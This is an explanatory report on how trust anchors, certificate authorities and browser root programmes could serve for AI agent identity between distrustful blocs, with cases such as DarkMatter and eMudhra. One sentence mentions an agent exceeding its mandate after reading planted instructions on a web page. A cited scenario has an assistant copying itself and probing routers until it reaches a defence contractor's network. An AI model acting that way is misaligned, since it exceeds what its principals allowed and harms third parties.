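# Trust anchors for AI agent identity when jurisdictions distrust each other

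## Certificates, trust anchors and what an AI agent needs certified

A trust anchor is a public key that software accepts without further proof and uses to verify everything else. Web browsers ship with a list of trust anchors called the root store. When a browser connects to a bank, it accepts the site as the bank's because a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose key traces back to that list, has signed a file tying the bank's name to the bank's key. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks for someone, now need something similar because they book, buy and negotiate with services that have never dealt with them before. An agent credential is a signed statement about an agent, tied to a key the agent controls. The body that signs it is the issuer.

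Suppose a shipping company runs an agent that arranges port services. The agent contacts a port in a rival bloc (a group of jurisdictions that broadly accept each other's issuers and distrust another group's), asks for the release of a container and offers to charge the company's account. It attaches a credential from an issuer in its home country. The port's software can verify the signature almost at once, but a valid signature gives the port no reason to believe the issuer, which answers to a government that the port's own government regards as hostile. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that when an agent crosses an organisational boundary, the receiving service typically has no prior basis for trusting the issuer, no shared vocabulary for reading the permissions in the credential, and no way to check the delegations behind it. Who could sit at the top of the chain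 that both the port and the shipping company would accept?

### Keys, signatures and chains

A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If even one character changes, the check fails. To prove control of a key, an agent signs something new, such as a random number the service has just sent, so a thief can't reuse a recording of an old exchange. Many agents instead carry API keys or bearer tokens, which are strings that work for whoever presents them. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such strings don't prove identity.

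A certificate identifies whose key made a signature, which the signature alone cannot show. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson et al., 2008) defines a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject. It also contains the issuer's name, a serial number, and the start and end dates of its validity, and the CA signs all of this information.

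No browser holds the keys of every CA, so certificates come in chains. At the top is the root, which serves as the trust anchor. The root CA signs a certificate for an intermediate CA, which does the everyday signing, and the intermediate signs the end certificate that the website or agent presents. Cooper and colleagues number the certificates from 1, nearest the anchor, to n, the one under test. The port's software would work through them like this:

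1. Take the anchor's name and public key from the local list. Nothing later in the procedure tests this choice.
2. Check that certificate 1 names the anchor as its issuer, and that the anchor's key verifies its signature.
3. Check that today falls within the certificate's dates, that the issuer has not revoked it, and that it breaks no limit set higher up. Every certificate except the last must also mark its subject as a CA.
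4. Take the public key out of certificate 1 and verify certificate 2 with it. The issuer of certificate 2 must be the subject of certificate 1. Repeat down to certificate n.
5. Check that certificate n names the party the software meant to deal with, and have that party sign something fresh with the matching private key.

If any check fails, the whole chain is rejected. The procedure does not determine which trust anchor to use in step 1. Cooper and colleagues call that choice "a matter of policy", and the rest of the algorithm runs the same way whichever anchor is chosen. One port can therefore accept a flawless chain that another port rejects, even if both run identical software, because their lists of trust anchors differ.

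Each certificate also has an expiry date, and a CA can revoke one early, for example because a thief has the private key. In the older method of revocation, the CA periodically signs and publishes a list of revoked certificates' serial numbers, and the relying party (whoever checks the credential) fetches a recent copy. If the CA publishes weekly, a revoked credential can keep working for up to a week. Checking each certificate online shortens that delay, but the relying party must then trust the service that answers and reveal to it which certificate it is checking, and when. Very short-lived credentials avoid most of these problems, because one that expires after an hour hardly needs revoking. However, the agent must then return to its issuer every hour, and the issuer can stop the agent simply by not replying.

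### Any authority, any name

On the web, a CA can generally certify any name (*A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)*, 2024), and a certificate issued without the name owner's consent lets its holder impersonate the owner. A CA in France can sign for a bank in Brazil, and browsers that trust the CA will accept the certificate. One compromised or malicious CA therefore endangers everyone who relies on the system, which *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) treats as one of the web's biggest certificate problems. Mozilla's list of trusted CAs alone held 144 CAs in August 2023 (Beck, Benjamin and colleagues, *TLS Trust Anchor Identifiers*, 2026).

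Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier email security scheme, from 1993, that had a single root under the Internet Society and allowed a CA to certify only names beneath its own in the naming tree. Software could check this rule. The 1996 certificate format replaced it with an optional field, the name constraint, which limits the names for which a CA's certificates are valid. Later fixes are partial. A domain owner can publish a record of which CAs may issue certificates for its name, but this has no effect on a CA that doesn't check the record. Public transparency logs help owners find a false certificate after it has been issued.

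If the port adds the shipping company's issuer to its list of trusted issuers because it wants that one customer, then under the web's rules that foreign issuer could also vouch for agents claiming to come from the port's own customs office.

### What a credential can claim

A basic website certificate certifies only that a key belongs to a particular name. An agent credential may have to certify several things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for enough information to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". These are separate facts, and different people are in a position to know them.

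| Claim | Who can witness it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent controls this key | The agent, by signing something fresh | Whose key it is |
| A certain legal entity operates the agent | A company register, or an issuer that has inspected one | Whether the entity approved this request |
| The agent acts for a certain person | That person, directly or through a login provider | What the person allowed |
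| The agent may do certain things | Whoever holds the right and granted it | Whether the agent will keep within it |
| The agent runs a certain model and software | The developer, a tester, or hardware that measures the software | What the software will do next |

Control of a key is easy to prove. The Singapore Consensus notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every web request it sends, so a receiving site can tell it from an impersonator. But the signature alone doesn't give the site any information about the customer who started the agent.

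The legal entity is harder to certify, because the authoritative record of a company is usually kept in its home state. The port may distrust the shipping company's government and still have no better source on whether the company exists.

The person an agent acts for is best placed to certify that relationship and the agent's permissions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, one of several schemes that *Provable Authority* (2026) reviews, expresses a user's consent as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead authenticates the agent to the merchant. Permissions also have to be narrow. *Delegation Rights* (2026) gives the example that permission to compare product listings should not become permission to pay. When one agent hands work to another, each handover should narrow the permissions further. Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed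 token format that records such a chain in checkable form, and no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions from one handover to the next.

Claims about an agent's model and software concern its provenance, meaning what it is made of and where it came from, whereas identity claims concern who answers for it. The port could know which company operates an agent without knowing which model it runs, or the reverse. Most current schemes cover only identity. For example, agents using Google's Agent2Agent protocol publish a descriptive "Agent Card" that may carry a signature, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party attests to the model behind it. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes an issuer that tests the claimed model before certifying it. A company registrar couldn't run those tests, just as a model tester has no special knowledge of who owns a shipping firm.

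An issuer can therefore be accepted for some claims and not others. The port could trust a foreign state's register to confirm that a company exists, but reject the same state's claims about the software. The certificate standard does not forbid this, since different applications may use different anchors. Each kind of claim should therefore have its own list of acceptable anchors.

None of the five claims shows that an agent will behave well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore proposes recording reliability in a separate document from identity. An agent with valid credentials can exceed its mandate a moment after the check, for example because a web page it read contained planted instructions, and the same model can act differently on the same input. Identification gives the port somebody to bill, block or sue. Suing is probably the weakest of these options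 across a hostile border, so the port relies on prepayment and blocking.

### What counts as the same agent

A certificate needs a subject, but it can be unclear what counts as a single AI agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends a cluster of small open-source agents to probe the routers. Three months later the FBI visits the householder because one of the agents involved used a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent whose build number is recorded on the decision. The agents involved could reasonably be counted as one, eighteen or some larger number. It is also unclear whether an agent remains the same one as its model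 and instructions change piece by piece.

If someone copies an agent together with its private key, a relying party cannot use cryptography to tell the copy from the original, and revoking the credential stops both. Giving each copy its own key solves this but can require a great many keys, since one configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, some of them for seconds. The Singapore Consensus cites research that finds persistent credentials infeasible for such agents. Standards bodies have not settled how to identify agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that a joint session at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, was still working out how to separate the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running instance. NIST has asked industry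 whether agent identities should be fixed or last for one task, and whether to tie them to hardware, software or organisations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper drew over 600 formal responses.

For now, the workable approach is to tie changing AI instances to a fixed accountable party. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity, which links each action to a human principal. A certificate cannot establish "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into distinct agents with stable goals. In the port's case, a national issuer could certify the shipping company, and the company's own system could sign credentials valid for an hour for each agent and subagent. The dispute between blocs would then concern one certificate near the top of the chain, and everything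 below it would depend on the company's honesty and competence.

### Two lists that may not overlap

Suppose the port accepts a set of anchors P for a given claim, and a bank in the shipping company's home bloc accepts a set Q for the same claim. A credential with a single chain satisfies both only if its anchor is in P ∩ Q. If P ∩ Q is empty, no such credential exists, however careful the issuer is. The agent also has to verify the port's identity, using its own list of anchors.

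In an IETF draft from November 2026, Beck and colleagues address the same difficulty in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. A server with only one certificate needs one that every client accepts. Under their scheme, the relying party signals which trust anchors it accepts, and the other side chooses among several certificates.

In *Trust is non-negotiable*, Jackson (2024), who works at Mozilla, objected to an earlier version and defended the existing arrangement. Jackson argued that cross-signing, in which an authority already on the list signs a newcomer's key, works well enough for the web, and that the lists overlap comfortably anyway. Android phones from 2011 shared 37 root certificates with the latest version, and those from 2020 shared 100. Jackson also thinks it helps that a website has to serve everybody from one system, because this forces browser makers to keep their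 requirements aligned. In Jackson's view, a mechanism for negotiating anchors would turn a commons into "a fragmented patchwork of private fiefdoms".

The overlap figures don't apply to agents in rival blocs, because they compare old and new versions of one company's list, and hostile states' lists have no such common origin. Cross-signing would also work poorly, because an authority that signs for a newcomer is responsible for it, and an issuer in the port's bloc would risk its own standing by vouching for an issuer in the other bloc. Jackson's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. Once agents routinely carry one credential per bloc, neither bloc loses much by drifting further from the other. The second credential also burdens the shipping company, which must now apply to an issuer that answers to the port's government.

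### Three fears about a foreign issuer

People who distrust a foreign issuer may fear quite different things. One fear is that the issuer will certify an impostor as a company's representative. A port that accepts the false credential can lose a container, and the impersonated company suffers too, even if it has never dealt with the issuer. This abuse at least leaves evidence, because the false credential carries the issuer's signature and anyone who obtains a copy can show it to others.

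The cut-off fear is that the issuer will refuse an honest agent a credential, revoke the one it has, or let it lapse. Nobody signs anything false in this case. A political refusal and a refusal over missing paperwork may look the same from outside, which makes the abuse hard to prove. The shipping company takes on this risk when it gets its second credential from the port's bloc.

Even if an issuer's credentials are all accurate and it refuses no one, people may still fear that it will track who deals with whom. Online revocation checks can reveal this, and the earlier version of the IETF draft, quoted by Jackson, mentioned privacy as a reason to prefer short-lived certificates. Short-lived certificates help, but the issuer still sees each renewal. Services can also pool their records if an agent shows the same identifier everywhere. Flanagan worries most about this kind of correlation, because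 an agent's dealings can reveal purposes as well as visits. Browsing records might show that someone looked at airline sites, while an agent's instructions might show that the person needs a flight under a certain price that accommodates a medical condition, to reach a job interview their employer doesn't know about. A shipping company's agent could similarly reveal its customers, volumes and timing to a rival state.

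One response is to require less identification. Flanagan argues that a service often needs to know that an agent has authority for an action, but not who granted it. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, go further by letting an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing the data in it. Otsuka and colleagues note that this can stop services from linking one visit to the next. But Flanagan also suggests that the most compelling reason to identify agents may be to settle liability when something goes wrong. That usually requires someone who can lift the anonymity afterwards, and whoever can do so can also use that power for tracking.

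Measures that reduce one risk tend to increase another. A public log of every credential would expose impostors but also let anyone see who operates which agents. Admitting more issuers makes it harder for any one of them to cut an agent off, but increases the number that could certify an impostor. Doing without online checks protects privacy but leaves revoked credentials in use for longer.

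## How browser makers admit and remove certificate authorities

On the web, four American organisations choose the trust anchors for nearly everybody. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root programme, a team with published rules for adding CAs to its root store and removing them. iPhones and Macs use Apple's list, Windows and most programs that run on it use Microsoft's, and Firefox and much free software use Mozilla's. Google launched its own list for Chrome in 2022; before then, Chrome mostly used the operating system's list.

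The list a program uses can matter a lot. In July 2014 Google discovered that an Indian government issuer had signed false certificates for Google's sites. Google engineer Adam Langley, quoted in The Register (2014), explained that most Windows programs trusted the false certificates because Microsoft's store contained the Indian government's root certificates. Firefox on the same computer didn't trust them, because Mozilla's list left those roots out. Even now a browser maker doesn't always control its own browser's list. Apple's policies keep Google's list out of Chrome on the iPhone, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), so Chrome users on the iPhone still depend on Apple's decisions about CAs.

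The programmes are not accountable to any particular outside body. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) reserves the company's right to act "as it deems appropriate and at its sole discretion". Google considers whether a CA's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it, and measures value mainly by use, meaning certificates that live sites present and Chrome relies on. A CA that serves only one small country's ministries therefore starts with a weak case for inclusion, however well it is run. EU law now restricts this discretion for authorities that member states have approved. Elsewhere, a rejected CA can do little except argue in public.

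### Shared rules, audits and public reports

All four browser makers share many of their rules. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and software makers, writes the Baseline Requirements, which include how a CA must check that a customer controls a domain. A ballot needs support from two-thirds of the voting CAs and more than half of the voting software makers. No member can grant an exemption from the requirements, and Google's policy applies this to Google too.

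Any programme can demand more than the Baseline Requirements, and CAs have to comply in practice. In 2019 the CAs voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a website certificate to about 13 months. A few months later Apple announced that its devices would reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020. The CAs complied because customers wouldn't buy certificates that fail on iPhones.

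Each CA must also hire an outside auditor every year to check its procedures. The programmes keep the results in the Common CA Database (CCADB), a shared record of each authority's roots, intermediates, audits and policies. When a CA breaks a rule, it publishes an incident report, usually on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Bugzilla, where anyone can question the report. One report there concerns eMudhra, an Indian CA that created four CA certificates on 11 July 2024 but did not enter them in the CCADB until 23 September, although Google's rules allowed seven days. Google's staff spotted the lapse in November 2025 while evaluating a root that eMudhra wanted Google to include.

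Programme managers seem to care less about a single mistake than about how the CA responds to it. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a practitioner's commentary, says they react badly when a CA argues that the rule it broke had nothing to do with security or asks for the rule to be changed during the incident, and worse when it promises a fix and doesn't deliver it.

### Getting onto a list

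For Chrome, admission goes roughly like this:

1. The CA sets up a root that serves only website certificates, supports automatic issuance and renewal, and passes an audit.
2. It files a Root Inclusion Request in the CCADB.
3. Google's staff check the file. If Google revises its policy before they decide, the request goes back to the CA, which must show that it meets the new version.
4. Members of the public get several weeks to comment.
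5. Google decides. If the answer is yes, an update to the root store carries the new root to users.

Each root programme makes its own decisions, and old devices that no longer receive updates never get a new root. New CAs therefore often start by having an established CA cross-sign them. In the 2010s a company could issue trusted certificates this way for years while its own application was pending.

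Browser makers can remove roots they have already admitted. Google is removing roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, and from September 2027 it will generally keep no more than two roots per owner.

### Getting taken off

The fastest tool is an emergency block on particular certificates. Chrome and Firefox regularly fetch short lists of certificates to reject (CRLSets for Chrome, OneCRL for Firefox), so a block can reach users within hours, without a software update. It suits a stolen key or a misused intermediate certificate, because the browser doesn't have to distrust the whole CA.

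Google used such a block in March 2015 against an intermediate certificate that CNNIC, the agency that runs China's national domain, had signed for an Egyptian company called MCS Holdings. The company had put the certificate's key in a proxy, a device that reads employees' encrypted traffic by posing as the sites they visit, and the proxy had produced certificates for Google's domain names. Google (2015) had no indication of abuse but concluded that CNNIC had delegated its authority to an organisation "not fit to hold it". Google then removed CNNIC's root from Chrome, but continued to accept a list of existing customers' certificates to avoid breaking their sites (Virus Bulletin, *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store*, 2015).

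A list of exceptions works for a small CA but becomes unwieldy for one with hundreds of thousands of customers. The programmes now prefer distrust by issue date, which lets existing certificates run until they expire and rejects new ones. But the issue date is hard to verify, because the CA itself writes the start date, and a CA facing distrust has an incentive to write an earlier one. The Chinese CA WoSign backdated certificates in 2016 to get round a ban on an outdated algorithm.

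Chrome can reject a CA's new certificates while still accepting its older ones, using timestamps from public logs to tell them apart. A CA must submit each website certificate to these logs, whose operators return signed timestamps. Chrome then accepts a certificate from the distrusted CA only if its earliest timestamp is no later than a cut-off set by Google. Google first used this method against the American CA Entrust in 2024. For Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary, the cut-off was the end of 31 July 2025, two months after Google's announcement. Site owners could delay moving to another CA by getting a new certificate just before the cut-off. Google deletes the CA's root once the last of the accepted certificates has expired. Companies that still want to trust the CA on their own computers can override the cut-off. Mozilla's method uses the start date that the CA writes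 in the certificate, so it depends more on the CA's honesty, backed by the threat of complete removal.

A programme can also keep a CA but put a name constraint on it. Google did this to ANSSI, the French state's cybersecurity agency, after a 2013 incident much like CNNIC's, and to the Indian government's authority in 2014. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) mentioned name constraints as a possible penalty if Chunghwa Telecom or NetLock stopped following the rules during the phase-out.

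### The main cases since 2011

| Authority and year | Country | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Netherlands | An intruder issued over 500 false certificates; someone used one against Gmail users in Iran | Browser makers removed it within weeks; it went bankrupt |
| CNNIC, 2015 | China | Gave an intermediate to a company that produced false Google certificates | Google removed the root but spared existing certificates; Mozilla rejected new ones |
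| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | China, Israel | Backdated certificates; hid WoSign's purchase of StartCom | Mozilla, Apple and Google rejected new certificates; full removal followed |
| Symantec, 2017 | United States | Poor control of partners; Google counted at least 30,000 doubtful certificates, which Symantec disputed | Phased out of Chrome by October 2018; Symantec sold the business |
| DarkMatter, 2019 | United Arab Emirates | Press reports of hacking for the government | Mozilla refused its root and blocked its intermediates |
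| TrustCor, 2022 | Panama, with staff in Canada | Ties to a company that spread data-collecting code | Mozilla and Microsoft rejected new certificates |
| Entrust, 2024 | United States | Years of compliance failures | Google and Mozilla distrusted it by issue date |
| Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock, 2025 | Taiwan, Hungary | Repeated compliance failures and unmet promises | Google distrusted them by issue date |
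| eMudhra, 2026 | India | Anyone could work out eight intermediate keys | Emergency block, removal of one root, distrust of another by issue date |

DigiNotar is the only one of these with known victims among the general public. Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock were removed after a series of smaller failures. Google described a pattern that included "unmet improvement commitments" when it explained the 2025 removals. SSL Insights' *Chrome Root Store Policy v1.6* similarly concludes from Entrust's case that a CA has to demonstrate progress, not just state good intentions.

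### DarkMatter and TrustCor

DarkMatter, a security company in Abu Dhabi, applied to join Mozilla's list in 2017. It was already issuing trusted certificates under intermediate certificates that another CA, QuoVadis, had signed. In January 2019 Reuters reported that DarkMatter had employed former American intelligence staff in a secret programme, Project Raven, which hacked the phones and computers of activists, journalists and rival governments on behalf of the UAE. DarkMatter denied the reports.

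Mozilla then held months of public discussion, in which nobody presented a false certificate issued by DarkMatter. Critics found that its serial numbers contained 63 bits of randomness where the rules required 64, but the same software setting had caused the same fault at Apple, Google and GoDaddy, so it was little reason to single out DarkMatter. Some participants argued that a company that passed its audits should be admitted, and that Mozilla should rely on objective criteria rather than newspaper reports. Mozilla replied that its policy concerns risk to users, and that an audit of certificate procedures can't show whether the owner would one day use the CA for spying. In July 2019 it refused the application and also blocked DarkMatter's existing intermediate certificates.

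TrustCor was a small CA on the major lists. In November 2022 the Washington Post reported that two researchers, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, had found Panamanian records listing the same officers for TrustCor and Measurement Systems. Measurement Systems had paid app developers to include code that harvested users' phone numbers and locations, and it had links to Packet Forensics, an American contractor that had sold interception equipment to US agencies. An early version of TrustCor's own email app contained the harvesting code. TrustCor denied any part in surveillance, and the researchers had no evidence that it had issued a false certificate. Mozilla questioned the company in public for about three weeks, found its answers unconvincing, and stopped accepting its new certificates from the end of November.

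In both cases the programme acted on who the owners were and what their associates did. That is a low standard of proof, but there is a reasonable argument for it. A state that controls a CA would probably use false certificates against only a few people, on networks it also controls, so the harm would be done before anyone found proof. The argument was stronger in 2019 and 2022, when the decisions were made, than it is today. Firefox began to require public logging only in 2025, and until then it would have accepted a false certificate that never appeared in a log.

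### eMudhra

The eMudhra case began with a technical mistake, and nobody has accused the company of spying. On 30 April 2025 it held a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA generates its signing keys. Some customers wanted their issuers in their own region, so eMudhra planned to export these keys to data centres in the United States and Europe. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) reconstructs the events from the company's statements on the public bug tracker. The hardware first generated sound keys. Staff then rehearsed the export by encrypting each key, decrypting it and loading it back. The rehearsal left two keys with the same label in the device, and the second was weak. eMudhra mistakenly used its root to sign certificates for the weak keys, and it sent the same keys to another CA, Sectigo, for cross-signing.

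eMudhra's eight private keys were easy to guess. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a whole number k, and the public key is the point Q = kG, where G is a publicly known point on a curve. When k is drawn at random from about 2³⁸⁴ possibilities, nobody can feasibly work out k from Q. But one of eMudhra's keys was 4, and all eight were below 256, according to the list in AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026). An attacker could find each key by computing G, 2G, 3G and so on up to 255G and comparing each result with the public key in the certificate. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, says this would take less than a second.

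Nobody noticed the flaw for almost 18 months. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that eMudhra acknowledged two independent audits had missed it. Google's staff reviewed eMudhra's database entries in November 2025 and caught the late paperwork, but not the problem with the keys. Anyone could have found that problem by running that short calculation on the public certificates, so the checks apparently focused on procedures and documents.

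On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne sent the root programmes the message "We have a problem here - Wayne", signed with each of the eight private keys. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google blocked them in Chrome the same day. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to the incident site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). eMudhra revoked the certificates, by its own account within 14 hours of discovery.

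Eight intermediate certificates were affected, six for websites and two for signing software, according to the Indian cybersecurity agency's advisory (reported in Kumar, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, 2026). eMudhra maintained that it had issued no customer certificates from them (IANS, *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident*, 2026), although its representative had written on the bug tracker that one of the issuers did go into production. The number of genuine certificates hardly affects the danger, because an attacker with any of the six website keys could have signed certificates for any site in the world.

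On 22 October eMudhra announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. The chairman said the business brought in only about 1% of revenue and blamed social media for the scrutiny. eMudhra's shares fell 20% that day, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw*. India's IT ministry announced an investigation but defended the company and complained of "fear mongering".

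eMudhra's exit from the business didn't settle the matter for Google. Google had already removed the root above the weak intermediates, but a second eMudhra root, G1, remained, and nobody had shown anything wrong with its key. In Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates under G1 that first appeared in a log after 16 November. Google explained that eMudhra had not answered questions about its handling of keys in a way that convincingly ruled out further risk, which put the burden of proof on the CA. The baseline rules have capped new website certificates at 200 days since March 2026, so the last G1 certificates that Chrome still accepts should expire by early June 2027.

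Greig describes eMudhra as one of the few Indian root authorities that the major browsers trusted. Its customers now need another CA, and eMudhra offered them certificates from Sectigo, which is based in the United States. Users also complained that two Indian government sites, one of them for registering small businesses, would not load securely. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) lists both complaints as duplicates of the eMudhra case.

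### Is removal geopolitical?

The details of these cases mostly don't suggest national bias, though a government that has just lost its only widely trusted CA could understandably suspect it. All four programmes are American, and nine of the eleven authorities in the table were foreign. But Symantec, one of the largest CAs in the world when Google began to phase it out, and Entrust, a long-established company, were both American. TrustCor had Canadian staff, and the intelligence ties that worried people led to a US government contractor. Other authorities in the table came from Taiwan, Hungary, the Netherlands, Israel and India, which are all partners or allies of the United States. Mozilla also admitted the Beijing Certificate Authority in 2023, years after it had acted against CNNIC and WoSign.

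The best evidence for the charge of national bias is probably Google's different treatment of ANSSI and CNNIC. Google compared the two incidents because in both, an intermediate certificate from a state-linked authority had ended up in a device that intercepted traffic. It continued to trust the French agency for French domains but stopped trusting the Chinese agency's root. This difference may have an innocent explanation, since the French key stayed inside the French state while CNNIC had let a foreign company hold one. Google may also have become stricter in the two years between the incidents. But we can't rule out that it gave a French agency the benefit of the doubt and didn't do the same for a Chinese one.

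A CA's size seems to explain how gently browser makers treat it at least as well as its nationality does. Because so many sites used Symantec's certificates, it had about 19 months between Google's first proposal and final distrust, while DigiNotar had days. This indirectly favours American CAs, since several of the biggest are American, and it would do so even if Google and Mozilla never considered foreign policy.

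The table's eleven cases over fifteen years are enough to refute the claim that the programmes remove only foreign authorities, but not to show that nationality makes no difference. That would require knowing how many authorities from each country committed similar faults and stayed on the lists, and which applicants withdrew or were refused, as Kazakhstan's government was when it applied to Mozilla. The cases also aren't independent, because the programmes read the same reports and often follow one another. The table includes no case in which the US government openly ordered a browser maker to drop a rival country's CA, so it provides little evidence of what would happen if it did.

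A harder problem with the DarkMatter standard is that two hostile blocs that each followed it honestly would end up with lists that barely overlap. The rule, to refuse any CA whose owner has credible ties to state hacking, is neutral as written. An American might apply it to a company in Abu Dhabi. A Chinese official who has read the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 could apply it just as sincerely to Google or Microsoft, which both run CAs. It worked for Mozilla because DarkMatter was an outlier in a community that mostly trusted its members. The port and the shipping company from the first section have no such community, and almost every issuer in one bloc would fail the other bloc's test.

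### Who would ship the list for agents?

On the web, CAs, auditors and the CA/Browser Forum all have some influence, but Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft decide which CAs are trusted through the lists they ship in their software. Similarly, whoever distributes the default list of issuers for agents, whether in an agent framework, a cloud platform or a payment network's software, will presumably decide which agents can deal with strangers, because few relying parties will edit the defaults.

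The browser makers have declined to choose certificate authorities for AI agents. Google's policy restricts Chrome's root store to certificates that identify websites. An agent that presents a certificate to a port does so as a client, and Chrome leaves servers to judge client certificates. From March 2027, new website certificates under Chrome's roots may not serve any other purpose, so an agent's operator won't be able to use one as the agent's credential. The port will need a separate list of trusted authorities and somebody to maintain it.

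Agents also rely on the existing lists to check that the bank or shop they have reached is genuine. The eMudhra case is rather discouraging here. Browsers could receive a block within hours, and they required public logging. The incident site found no log entries for certificates from the eight intermediates, and concludes that nobody could have attacked the browsers that enforce logging. But many other clients don't check logs or fetch revocation lists, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against them during those 18 months.

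Many agents are such clients, often running on servers and reaching websites through libraries for Python, Node.js or Go, each with its own way of finding trust anchors. The incident site's table of fixes covers all three languages, the download tool curl and several Linux distributions, but some entries were still marked "pending" when it was compiled. A fix takes effect only after an operator installs it and, often, rebuilds and restarts the program. Greig quotes Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype, who expects the long tail to include forgotten containers and devices with their own certificate bundles. The weak intermediates were due to expire in April 2040, so outdated software that ignores revocation could go on accepting them for more than a decade.

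These clients also lack options less drastic than removing a root. *What the eMudhra certificate compromise means for your apps* (Owen, 2026) explains that most non-browser software cannot block a single intermediate. Mozilla therefore removed the whole root from its list on 20 October to protect the many programs that copy the list, although Firefox didn't need the change. Jackson warned that those programs would be unable to reach some servers until the servers switched to other certificates. Removing the root may not have protected every client, because Sectigo's cross-signatures gave the weak intermediates a second path, and any client that trusted the root at the end of that path had to block it too.

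Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, counted about 22,000 connection attempts with the keys in one week, according to AiSeek's summary. The count doesn't distinguish attackers from researchers, and many of the attempts may have been tests by curious people.

Agent issuers would therefore need a system for distributing warnings about compromised or unreliable issuers, and the software may not have one. If the port learns on a Saturday night that a foreign issuer's key has leaked, it needs a way to block that issuer's intermediates before Monday without cutting off every honest company in the other bloc. Distrust by issue date would be the obvious way to wind down an issuer that has merely become unreliable, but agent credentials may not meet its two requirements. The date has to come from someone other than the issuer, which on the web means a log operator, and existing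 credentials have to last long enough for their holders to find a replacement. A website under eMudhra's remaining root may have months, and a shipping company whose own certificate lasts a year would also have time. An agent that depends on the issuer for hourly credentials would not, unless its operator had already signed up with a second issuer that the port accepts.

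## Kazakhstan's interception certificate and the browsers' response

A government that can't get its root into the browser makers' lists can still tell people to add it to their own devices, and Kazakhstan tried both. In November 2015 it changed its communications law to require internet providers to apply a "national security certificate" to all traffic to and from foreign destinations, which would let the state decrypt that traffic. Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest provider, which is state-owned, announced that it would comply. The plan lapsed after several organisations sued, according to *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020), the main technical study of the case.

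### The request to Mozilla

In *Nation State MITM CA's ?*, a January post on Mozilla's policy forum, Wouters (2016) asked whether Firefox should block the Kazakh root. (MITM stands for "man in the middle", someone who sits between the two ends of a connection.) Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied that the government had just applied to have the root trusted.

The application lacked an audit, and Peter Bowen, another participant, argued that Mozilla should treat it like any other incomplete application. He added that a CA that intercepts traffic could hardly pass the audit anyway, because a CA must check that its customer controls the domain in the certificate. The only way around this that Bowen could imagine was for the government to claim that its position on the network gave it control of every domain.

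Mozilla took the request no further and later described it as denied. In the bug report *Kazakhstan to MITM all HTTPS traffic*, Wilson concluded in 2016 that no other action was necessary. Around 2017 the state agency behind the root applied again in *Add Root Certification Authority of the Republic of Kazakhstan (root.gov.kz)*. The new application included an online survey in which 57% of respondents supported adding the root, but it still had no auditor. Mozilla closed it about two years later. Mozilla had to judge whether DarkMatter could be trusted, but it could close Kazakhstan's request on the missing audit alone.

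### Three weeks in 2019

The government returned to the plan soon after the presidential election of 9 June 2019, which brought mass protests and an internet blackout, according to Global Voices' *Kazakhstan pauses interception of encrypted traffic, but for how long?* (2019). On 17 July it instructed providers to tell customers to install a new root certificate, Qaznet Trust Network, on every phone and computer. One operator warned customers by text message that without it they would have "problems while accessing certain Internet resources". In *MITM on all HTTPS traffic in Kazakhstan*, Firefox user u643384 reported the interception to Mozilla and asked it to block the root even for people who had installed it.

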